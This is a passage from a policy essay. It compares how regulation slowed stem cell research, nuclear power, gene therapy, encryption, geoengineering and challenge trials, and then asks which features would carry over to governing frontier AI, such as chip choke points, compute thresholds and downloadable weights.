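The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010 appeared in the first five years after Thomson's paper, so even a deep US shortfall in those years hardly affects the US share for the whole period. The evidence fits a single delay of a few years, which ended before President Obama lifted the restrictions in March 2009. Work on creating new cell lines, which the policy had singled out, suffered somewhat more.

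The restrictive countries, such as Germany and Italy, did much worse. Their share of embryonic stem cell research was less than half their share of the other two fields. Many of them had banned all or large parts of the research, so their scientists couldn't turn to private donors as Americans did. A strict national rule can evidently keep a field small in one country for at least a decade, even while it grows quickly elsewhere.

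### Local and global slowdowns

The effect of a national rule on the world depends on three things:

world loss = s × d × (1 − m)

Here s is the country's share of the world's work, d is the fraction of its own work that it loses, and m is the fraction of the lost work that other countries take up. If a country with a third of the world's research loses 40% of its own research, the world loses about 13% if other countries take up none of the lost work, and about 7% if they take up half.

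Furman and colleagues found no detectable worldwide drop in stem cell research relative to RNA interference. This is only weak evidence that m was close to 1, because an estimate based on 16 core papers could easily miss a loss of 10%. Vakili and colleagues offer better evidence that work moved. Nearly 30% of US papers in the field had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with flexible policies. People working on stem cells in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that they saw American reluctance as an opportunity. The US limits may therefore have encouraged foreign research that would not otherwise have happened.

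If several countries adopt similar rules, s rises and m falls, because the work has fewer places to go. Gene therapy came closer to this than stem cell research did, because trials stopped in several countries at once after the leukaemias in France.

### The regulatory ratchet and its exceptions

A rule may last at home even if the work it restricts can move abroad. Many people expect it to, because the regulatory ratchet makes rules hard to loosen. Jeffrey Heninger gives some reasons for this in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. Legislators and regulators have to respond to new problems, but have little incentive to repeal old rules. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence.

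Heninger cites recombinant DNA as an example of a lasting slowdown, because some restrictions outlived the moratorium. But NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, within about two years of issuing them. The US stem cell policy did not last either, because a new president reversed it.

Even nuclear regulation, the usual example of rules that only tighten, has been eased. In 1994 several utilities hired consultants to study the nuclear regulator, the NRC. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the consultants found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees they surveyed reported retribution for refusing the NRC's requests. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third. In 2000, after a trial at eight reactors, the NRC introduced a system of oversight that concentrated on the problems most important for safety. The industry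 welcomed it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry.

The reform probably didn't make the plants much more productive. They ran at just over 60% of capacity in the 1980s and reached about 90% around 2000, so most of the improvement came before the reform could have had any effect.

Governments can therefore loosen rules, but it may take a long time. The NRC's reform came 21 years after Three Mile Island. NIH and President Obama moved faster because neither needed a new law. The EU's law on gene-edited plants needed the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments. We can't tell from these examples how strong the ratchet is, because nobody has a complete list of the rules governments have tried and failed to loosen.

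### US nuclear reform since 2024

The US is now trying to loosen its nuclear rules on a much larger scale.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The ADVANCE Act tells the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 orders a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules |
| March 2026 | Final rule creating a new route to a licence for advanced reactors |
| May 2026 | Proposed rule for microreactors and others with similar risks |
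| July 2026 | Proposed overhaul of licensing, safety oversight and siting |
| October 2026 | Final rule on designs that other departments have already authorised |

The ADVANCE Act passed with large majorities from both parties. It also lowered fees, so in 2025 developers of advanced reactors paid $148 for each hour of the NRC's work, less than half the normal rate. President Trump's order gave the agency 18 months for its review and required deadlines for licensing decisions and caps on its fees. It also told the agency to reconsider the ALARA rule on radiation doses. By July 2026, according to Longstreth and colleagues, the order had led to more than 25 efforts to write or revise rules.

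Congress asked for the new route for advanced reactors in a law that took effect in 2019, and the NRC took about seven years to finish it. A 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had predicted that writing such a rule would take several years and probably would not speed up licensing. The rule did take several years, and developers have barely had time to test whether it speeds up licensing. The overhaul proposed in July is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), so companies will need time to learn how to use it even if it makes licensing simpler.

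The October rule is narrower. Companies can now build demonstration reactors with permission from the Department of Energy or the military. If a company later wants a commercial licence for the same design, the NRC will let it use the earlier authorisation as evidence that the design is safe. The company still has to show how that evidence meets the NRC's requirements and explain any changes to the design or the site.

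The best evidence so far that licensing has become faster is the construction permit for Long Mott, a planned plant in Texas where four small gas-cooled reactors from X-energy would supply steam and electricity to a Dow chemical works. The NRC issued the permit on 9 November 2026. It was the third permit for an advanced reactor that year, and agency staff had finished the safety review a month early, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

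The NRC's chairman said the agency had kept to its 18-month schedule. Dow's subsidiary had applied in late March 2025, more than 19 months earlier, so the agency presumably started counting when it accepted the application for review. Nineteen months falls between the average waits for 1967 and 1968, so the NRC is now about as fast as its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was before the long delays of the 1970s. But the AEC received 25 applications in 1967, and the NRC may slow down again if it gets that many.

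The executive order can be only part of the explanation, because Dow's subsidiary applied two months before President Trump signed it. X-energy's chief executive credits the NRC's staff and reforms that Congress had ordered over the previous six years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

Dow has not committed to building the plant. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and an executive said it would judge the project on "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability". If Dow goes ahead, construction could begin late this decade and the plant could start up early in the next. If it started up in 2032, the wait for the permit would account for less than a quarter of the time from application to startup.

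Long Mott still needs a separate operating licence, as reactors did in the 1970s. Dow plans to have the design, equipment and materials ready before it spends most of the money. This should reduce the risk of expensive changes during construction, whether a regulator orders them or engineers make them to fix a mistake.

### Why orders may not return with the permits

The US has tried to revive nuclear power before. Congress offered loan guarantees and tax incentives in 2005. The NRC's budget rose from $669 million that year to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff grew by about a third. By 2010, utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but demand was weak and gas was cheap, and construction started on only four. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan then renewed public fears and took up much of the NRC's time.

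The companies that did build found that suppliers had disappeared, skilled workers were scarce and fewer students were studying nuclear engineering. After decades without new orders, the industry had lost much of its know-how. The standard formula for learning leaves this loss out, because it assumes that unit cost depends on the total an industry has ever built. If an industry instead lost 5% of its know-how in each year that it built nothing, it would keep about 21% after 30 such years (0.95^30). At 10% a year, it would keep about 4%.

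A slowdown can therefore outlast the rules that contributed to it. Suppliers won't open factories without orders, utilities won't order while reactors are expensive, and reactors stay expensive partly because nobody has the factories or the practice. Faster permits make ordering a reactor less risky, but they don't break this cycle. A government can break it by paying for the first few plants, as the US is doing in part for Long Mott, or a customer can break it by ordering many copies of one design. In China, where construction never stopped for so long, costs have been stable.

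Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s mainly because demand was growing more slowly and borrowing was expensive, so regulation doesn't fully explain the loss of suppliers either. Demand is now rising again, largely because of data centres, and investment in new nuclear companies reached a record in 2025. If orders return, it will be hard to tell how much the reforms contributed. Longstreth and colleagues also warn that reforms that go too far could damage public confidence in nuclear safety. A serious accident at a plant licensed under the new rules would probably lead to stricter ones.

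### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the US banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of their sonic booms. Concorde, the British-French airliner, could still fly at full speed over the Atlantic, and did so until 2003. No airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since. An airline that wants to fly from New York to Los Angeles can't avoid the ban by moving abroad, so one country's rule removed some of the best routes from the world market.

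The ban may not have been decisive, however. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect. Airlines had known for years that a ban was likely, but they also knew that Concorde burned a lot of fuel and had only about 100 seats. Rising oil prices later that year made its finances worse. Nobody built a successor, even for the routes over the sea that remained open.

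In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban within 180 days and to limit noise instead of speed. The order also requires permanent noise standards by June 2027. The technology has improved since Concorde. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. But as with reactors, companies still have to build the product once the rules allow it, and none has yet flown a successor to Concorde.

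### Catch-up growth after a halt

Even a complete halt may delay a field only slightly if progress speeds up afterward to catch up. Some AI researchers worry about this because computer chips would keep improving during a pause. Developers could use the better chips as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then advance so fast that the pause would have made things more dangerous.

Heninger looked for examples of this in other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and another with 21 case studies of technological progress. He was looking for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend.

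The closest match Heninger found in his work for AI Impacts was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, it made little progress until 1963. It then rose very quickly for two years because drivers had begun to use jet engines. Engineers had developed these for military aircraft during the war, and private buyers could hardly get them before the late 1950s. The record still didn't quite reach its old trend, and then progress paused again. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on the record. With more at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

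Optical cables provide little evidence about what happens after a ban, although they fit the pattern on the graph even better. Their capacity grew, stalled and then rapidly returned to trend, but the stall had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. American industry improved greatly in those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers should have been able to catch up afterwards. He couldn't find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. But consumption is a poor substitute for cost, because the Depression had made people poorer and some may have lost the habit of drinking.

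Heninger suggests three reasons why catch-up growth is rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely, so the field returns under stricter rules than it had before.
- A ban destroys the excitement that attracts investors and talented people. Investors may come back quickly, but people who have started other careers may not.
- The halt reduces demand for the field's main input, which then improves more slowly. Fast cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

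Nuclear power and gene therapy give some support to the second reason. The first is weaker as an argument about catch-up growth, because it explains why few bans are both complete and later fully reversed, not what happens after such a reversal. Heninger's graphs would give little guidance if a government did lift a ban completely.

The search could also have missed smaller examples. After the recombinant DNA moratorium, laboratories had better tools and probably made up some of the lost months, but a delay that short might not show on a graph of yearly figures. US stem cell research made a larger recovery, from 40% of its expected level in 2003 to roughly its full expected level in 2007, which means it grew about 26% a year faster than expected. This isn't an example of growth after a ban, because the funding limits were still in force and researchers had found ways around them.

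Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than quickly catch up to its old trend. His search gives good reason not to treat rapid catch-up as the normal outcome, but it included too few complete halts to show that catch-up is unlikely after one. Even if rapid catch-up followed one complete halt in four, a researcher who examined only three halts would find no example of it 42% of the time.

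## Which features made rules slow a field

Nuclear power, new medicines, gene therapy and recombinant DNA research all slowed after being restricted, but for very different lengths of time. To see which features of the rules mattered, it helps to compare these cases with one in which a government tried hard to control a technology and failed, and with two in which ethical norms, rather than law, set many of the limits.

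### US export controls on encryption

Encryption turns a message into code that only someone with the right key can read. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, explains that until the 1970s few people outside government used it regularly, so the US needed no explicit controls. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public key cryptography, which lets two people write to each other secretly without first sharing a secret key.

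The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer recounts that it tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. An NSA employee also warned a professional society of engineers that a conference talk by Hellman's group might break the export laws. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the talk went ahead after the university's lawyers looked into it. In 1979 the agency tried discussing its concerns openly with academics, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of new research.

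For the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions. A company generally couldn't export strong encryption unless the product set aside a spare key for authorised requests. Meanwhile banks, online shops and hospitals came to depend on secure connections. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes how companies, privacy campaigners and technologists from across the political spectrum worked together against the controls. Free-speech cases also made the controls harder to enforce. On 14 January 2000 the government loosened the rules, which the industry regarded as a victory (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

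The controls failed mainly because the government was trying to stop an idea from spreading. Anyone could read how public key cryptography worked and write a program that used it, and copying the program cost almost nothing. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. Foreign companies without such restrictions could sell strong encryption, and some evidence suggests that American companies lost customers to them. Vermeer puts more weight on the loss of consensus caused by officials no longer consulting the affected companies. That helps explain when the controls ended, but agreement among Americans would not have bound programmers abroad.

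The controls still slowed the use of strong encryption inside the US, and Vermeer thinks they very likely limited its spread worldwide. But determined users, who probably worried the NSA most, could get it anyway.

### Geoengineering

Heninger's three case studies in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cover nuclear power and two practices that norms have held back more than laws have. One of those practices is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. The most common proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it, although it isn't explicitly illegal.

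Opponents of solar geoengineering have acted at three stages, and blocking an early stage prevents the later ones. Before 2006 scientists avoided the subject, publishing only one or two papers a year on it. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. At the next stage, outdoor experiments, researchers tried twice between 2010 and 2023 to arrange a test in the stratosphere, and neither test took place. Most climate scientists opposed such tests, and government funders tend to follow their advice. Environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, campaigned against individual experiments. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) counts only a handful of small outdoor experiments in geoengineering as a whole.

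The last stage is large-scale use. Governments seem unwilling to consider it without experiments that measure the risks, and opponents object to these experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe.

It is less clear how much anyone wanted to use geoengineering. The trillions would benefit the whole world, while Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and an oil company would risk a backlash for a marginal gain. Rick Korzekwa, who wrote AI Impacts' summary of the case studies, thinks this uncertainty about who could capture the gains is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He also isn't surprised that nobody has used geoengineering yet, since it would work within months or years and the costs of warming are not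 yet very high. That reasoning doesn't explain the lack of research as well, so the norm probably did hold back experiments. But governments might not have used the technology by now even without the norm.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. These trials need far fewer people than ordinary ones and can produce an answer in about two months. In the US, an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve the trial first. Congress created these boards in 1974 after a series of abuses, including hepatitis experiments on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School. The boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria, flu and cholera. But AI Impacts notes that researchers can't appeal a refusal, and that boards, like the FDA,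 get more blame for mistakes than credit for successes.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials, but the first such trial finished only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have saved two months, because the ordinary trials took four months. A study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* puts the saving at one to eight months. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2021), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan blamed excessive caution for much of the pandemic's harm, and Ben Bramble replied that challenge trials would have helped less than people supposed.

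The timetable supports Bramble. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that causes only mild illness. Heninger estimates that this preparation normally takes 12 to 18 months, and 8 at the fastest, but the two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have finished it by July 2020. If they had started in January, when scientists first had the virus's genetic sequence, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer published its results anyway. The boards could therefore have caused a long delay only if their earlier caution is also why preparation takes so long. Korzekwa suspects that more practice would have made researchers at least somewhat better at challenge trials.

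Heninger and Korzekwa also differ on how strong the temptation was. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by finishing two months sooner. Korzekwa isn't sure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly. The norm may have weakened since then, judging by the title of a December 2025 editorial, *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*.

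### The features compared

The table compares the seven cases on nine features. Its entries are rough judgements, and the last row gives the length of each slowdown, whatever its cause.

| Feature | Nuclear power | New medicines | Gene therapy | Recombinant DNA | Encryption | Geo-engineering | Challenge trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | yes | yes | yes | for federal grants | for exports | for outdoor tests | yes |
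| Visible choke point | building site | sale | trial | grants | no | outdoor test | ethics board |
| Burden of proof on developer | yes | yes | yes | partly | for exports | in practice | yes |
| Few, identifiable developers | yes | many, but identifiable | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Control of funding | no | no | partly | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Restrictive professional norms | weak | some | some | strong | weak | strong | strong |
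| Public accident or scandal | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Large capital at risk from delay | yes | yes | some | no | no | no | no |
| Rules changed midway | tightened | tightened | both | loosened | loosened | no fixed rules | case by case |
| Slowdown | decades | lasting | about a decade | months | partial | decades | months at most for Covid |

When a rule requires permission in advance, companies have to wait by default, but not necessarily for long. In 1966 US utilities still got reactor permits in about a year, and the drug industry boomed under the 1938 safety law. Requiring permission lets a regulator demand evidence, and the slowdown depends on how much it demands.

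The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. A developer who has to prove safety must wait for open questions to be answered, but can continue in the meantime if the regulator has to prove harm. The drug law of 1962 both shifted this burden and raised the standard of evidence, so we can't tell from the fall in new drugs which change had the larger effect. Geoengineers face a similar burden without any statute, because their opponents have persuaded funders and advisory committees to apply one. Before 2006, scientists avoided the subject even though they didn't need permission to write papers about it.

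A choke point is an input, place or permission that developers can't avoid and that a regulator can see and control. The encryption controls failed largely because they lacked one. With a good choke point, such as access to American patients, the number of developers hardly matters. But a choke point doesn't guarantee a slowdown. Regulators could see reactor building sites in the 1960s too, when utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers.

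Developers are easier to bring into compliance when there are few of them. Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that nuclear power was easier to control because there were few plants, and recombinant DNA research because the biologists formed a small, closely connected community. Although the biologists complied, they lost only months. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that innovation in an industry usually happens in one or a few cities, and that if rules destroy such a cluster, it typically doesn't move to another country. The evidence includes two advanced reactors in China whose designs derive from American and German experiments of the 1960s. But foreign companies readily took up encryption, which needed no reactor or specialised supplier.

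Control of funding can slow a field if nobody else is willing to pay. It let NIH restrict university biologists but not companies, and private money soon replaced much of the funding that US stem cell researchers lost. Geoengineering has had no comparable group of private backers, so public funders' reluctance has hurt it much more. Development of reactors and new medicines slowed even though regulators didn't control their funding.

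Professional norms can hold back a whole field without a law, since most scientists want to keep their jobs and reputations. But norms depend on a few influential people and don't bind everyone. Crutzen did much to end the taboo on geoengineering papers. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, despite scientists' calls for a moratorium and Chinese regulations against it. Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the work and didn't stop it. Norms are much less useful if a single violation could do great harm.

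Accidents often prompt new rules, but the rules don't always slow the field. The 1938 drug law was a response to a mass poisoning. According to AI Impacts, Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum after Chernobyl, and the country closed all four of its plants. France, however, went on to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Recombinant DNA research and geoengineering both slowed without an accident. An accident seems to matter most when already organised opponents can use it, or when the technology has few satisfied users to defend it, as with gene therapy in 2003.

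The last two features, capital at risk and rules that can change midway, did most of their damage when they occurred together, as in backfits to half-built reactors. NIH's guidelines changed too, but a biologist who had to switch to another plasmid lost only weeks of work. Large investments don't always cause long delays either, since Japanese utilities built their reactors quickly.

In nuclear power and new medicines, the two clearest cases of rules with a lasting effect, developers couldn't avoid a choke point, regulators could raise the standard of evidence, and delay was expensive. This combination is the most plausible explanation of how rules slow a field for a long time, but seven cases can't prove it. Nine features, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and the cases cover at most seven of them.

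### Early rules and Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little about a technology's harms while it is easy to control, and by the time they know more, control is "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe how a technology becomes entrenched. Electricity planners, for example, build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the planners conclude they were right to build.

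Among the four main cases, early rules generally slowed a field less than later ones, even though a technology may be easiest to control early on. The recombinant DNA rules came earliest and delayed the field as a whole by only months. Gene therapy grew quickly for a decade despite close oversight from the start. US nuclear and drug rules had their largest effects after Congress, the courts and regulators tightened them, and by then both industries already had products in use.

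The cases support the first half of Collingridge's dilemma fairly well. The biologists of 1974 had to guess at the hazards, and NIH relaxed its rules when the guess began to look too pessimistic. The second half holds only on a careful reading. Regulators did manage to control reactors and medicines late, so entrenchment didn't make control impossible, but control was expensive and slow, as Collingridge said it would be. The expense is a drawback for someone who wants to make a technology safer, but it helps someone who wants to slow the technology down, because it slows development.

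Collingridge also listed what makes a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear plants have all four, so late rule changes were expensive to comply with for the same reason that design mistakes are expensive to correct.

Early rules can still be strong. Opponents blocked geoengineering before anyone had run the first experiment in the stratosphere, and they have held it back far longer than the moratorium held back recombinant DNA, probably because fewer of the people who mattered wanted the work to continue. The biologists were keen to resume recombinant DNA research and their funders agreed, and the biologists helped write rules that could be loosened. Geoengineering had few supporters with money or influence, and most of the relevant scientists opposed it.

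Parson thinks the age of a technology matters less than whether people understand how it does harm. A new engine may give off familiar pollutants, which regulators already know how to measure and limit. The hardest cases came when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use. In the 1970s, for example, chemists found that the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Even in these cases, regulators gradually gained control. Parson also points out that millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Car makers went on selling cars under the new limits, so late rules can change a technology without stopping it.

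### Cases people cite because the field slowed

People who cite nuclear power as a precedent usually do so because it slowed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* also openly selects cases by their outcome, collecting those in which someone could have gained from a technology but held back out of concern for others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases that Heninger studied and eleven more that AI Impacts has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Such a collection can show that restraint is possible, but not how often a given kind of rule produces it.

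Suppose that 100 technologies need advance permission and 5 of them slow sharply. A researcher who studies only those 5 will find the permission rule in every one and may conclude that it nearly always slows a field, although only 5% of the technologies under the rule slowed sharply. Heninger accepts that most technologies face neither a ban nor rules that stifle them. Civil aviation is a useful check because it has strict approval rules, few large manufacturers, enormous investments and very public accidents, yet it has grown for decades while becoming much safer.

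Selection can also mislead in the other direction. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate restraint because they rarely hear of technologies that nobody built. For example, most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered ended without a bomb. Maas also says that English inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need proper analysis.

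It is often unclear why a technology failed. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries could explain it at least as well. Some of the 160 technologies may have failed because they didn't work or nobody would pay for them. Until someone separates such failures from cases of restraint, we can't reliably say how often technologies were restrained, compared with the many that went ahead.

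Maas also identifies conditions that seem to have helped countries or companies hold back on their own: development was long and uncertain, with no profitable product along the way; a single institution controlled the work; or the public disliked the idea. These conditions mostly concern the technology and its backers rather than the rules. The fewer companies lose by obeying a rule, the less strict it may need to be, and even a strict rule may fail if thousands of them lose.

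### Slower but not necessarily safer

A rule that slows a technology may not reduce the harm it was meant to prevent, and the technologies used instead may do more harm. Heninger estimates that if the US got another fifth of its electricity from nuclear power, it would avoid about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution if the nuclear power replaced coal, and about 2,000 if it replaced natural gas. But safety rules aren't responsible for all of these deaths. Utilities cancelled many reactors because demand had slowed, and not every cancelled reactor would have replaced a coal plant.

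Reactors might also have been less safe under looser rules. Parson credits their good safety record partly to several independent layers of protection, but accepts that the industry may be more cautious than it needs to be. The effect of having less nuclear power is easier to isolate in Germany, where the government closed working reactors. A study that Heninger cites found that closing half of the country's nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

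The encryption controls directly harmed security. Engineers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards to satisfy the controls, and many systems kept these options long after the controls had ended. The weak options led to serious vulnerabilities that became known in 2015, and Vermeer reports that in 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio standard used by emergency services.

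Challenge trials have a good safety record. Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* describes a review in which 0.2% of volunteers had a serious adverse event and none died. This record is hard to interpret because the boards that approve these trials may have been too cautious, or they may have approved only trials that were likely to be safe.

The recombinant DNA guidelines slowed their field less than most of these rules did, and they did more to encourage safer methods. They often let a team that used weakened bacteria work in a less elaborate laboratory, which gave biologists a practical reason to develop strains that couldn't survive outside the lab.

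## Which of these features carry over to AI

An AI model may take months to train, but its developer can then copy it in minutes and use it to help build the next one before anyone outside the company has seen it. A reactor's builder can do neither, and a drug company has little use for a medicine it can't sell. The same rule that slowed reactors or medicines might therefore fail to slow AI.

### Rules in force and proposals

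The most developed law is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to sell a model. If the Commission does nothing, the sale goes ahead, as drug sales did under the US drug law of 1938 when the regulator did nothing.

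The US has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, six large AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

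*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the much stricter law outlined in Amodei's November essay. Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) when they started training it or using it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. A government agency could block a release or even a training run if the model was too capable for its safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. States could add stricter rules in most areas.

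On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise the limits as developers proved that their safeguards worked, but Parekh points out that they specify no role for government and no means of enforcement.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that companies may be accepting some limits to avoid a crackdown like this one.

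### Chips and data centres as a choke point

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. The data centres that house them need land, cooling and large amounts of electricity, so a government can find them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. Among these, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical and come from a few suppliers. Baker concludes that inspectors could probably verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear treaties, if they concentrate on chips and develop their methods in advance.

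Sastry and colleagues also accept that the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. An inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its owner is doing there, since companies can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Regulators would need records of how companies use their chips, or evaluators on site, to make data centres as useful a choke point as reactor sites.

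Efficiency gains weaken any limit that counts computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, and a model takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today. After 16 months, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, which no longer exceeds the EU's threshold. After five years, it would take about 1/180 of the original amount. A regulator can lower the threshold, as the European Commission has the power to do, but the rule then covers more and more developers. If AI speeds up research into efficiency, the halving time gets shorter.

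The most advanced models will still need a great many chips, so chip controls can slow the leaders. These controls are much less suited to keeping a known capability out of everyone's hands for decades, which is partly why it matters what a rule measures. Parekh reports that Amodei considered capping the computing power used for research but now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because developers could then move faster by making their models safer. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge capabilities.

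Downloadable models are a bigger gap. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, a regulator faces the same problem as the US officials who tried to control encryption. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't erase the copies people have already downloaded. A choke point at the data centre therefore has to work before the weights are published. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because users can customise a downloaded model and remove most of its safeguards.

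American rules also don't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and a simple calculation shows how tight this limit is. Suppose Chinese developers are L months behind and keep going at full speed, while American companies slow to a fraction r of their old speed. The lead disappears after L/(1 − r) months. By then the Americans have made rL/(1 − r) months' worth of progress, and the difference between the two is

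delay = L/(1 − r) − rL/(1 − r) = L

With an eight-month lead over Chinese developers, American companies could go at half speed for 16 months or stop completely for eight before losing it. Either way, they would gain only eight months, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. They could gain more if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, because Chinese progress would then slow down too.

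Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead, but they may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In 1946 the US proposed that an international body should control nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected this plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants the US to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and China might see this in the same way. He mentions that the White House has at least taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

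Local planning rules for data centres could also become a choke point. According to Parekh, candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in November in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. As with Japanese reactor sites, local refusals could stop a project before a company has spent much on it. But such refusals would restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones, and companies could build elsewhere.

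### Models that never leave the company

Pre-market approval slowed medicines because drug companies earn nothing from a drug until they can sell it. But an AI company can use an unapproved model to write code, run experiments and design the next model. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, a rule that applies only to sales might not cover it.

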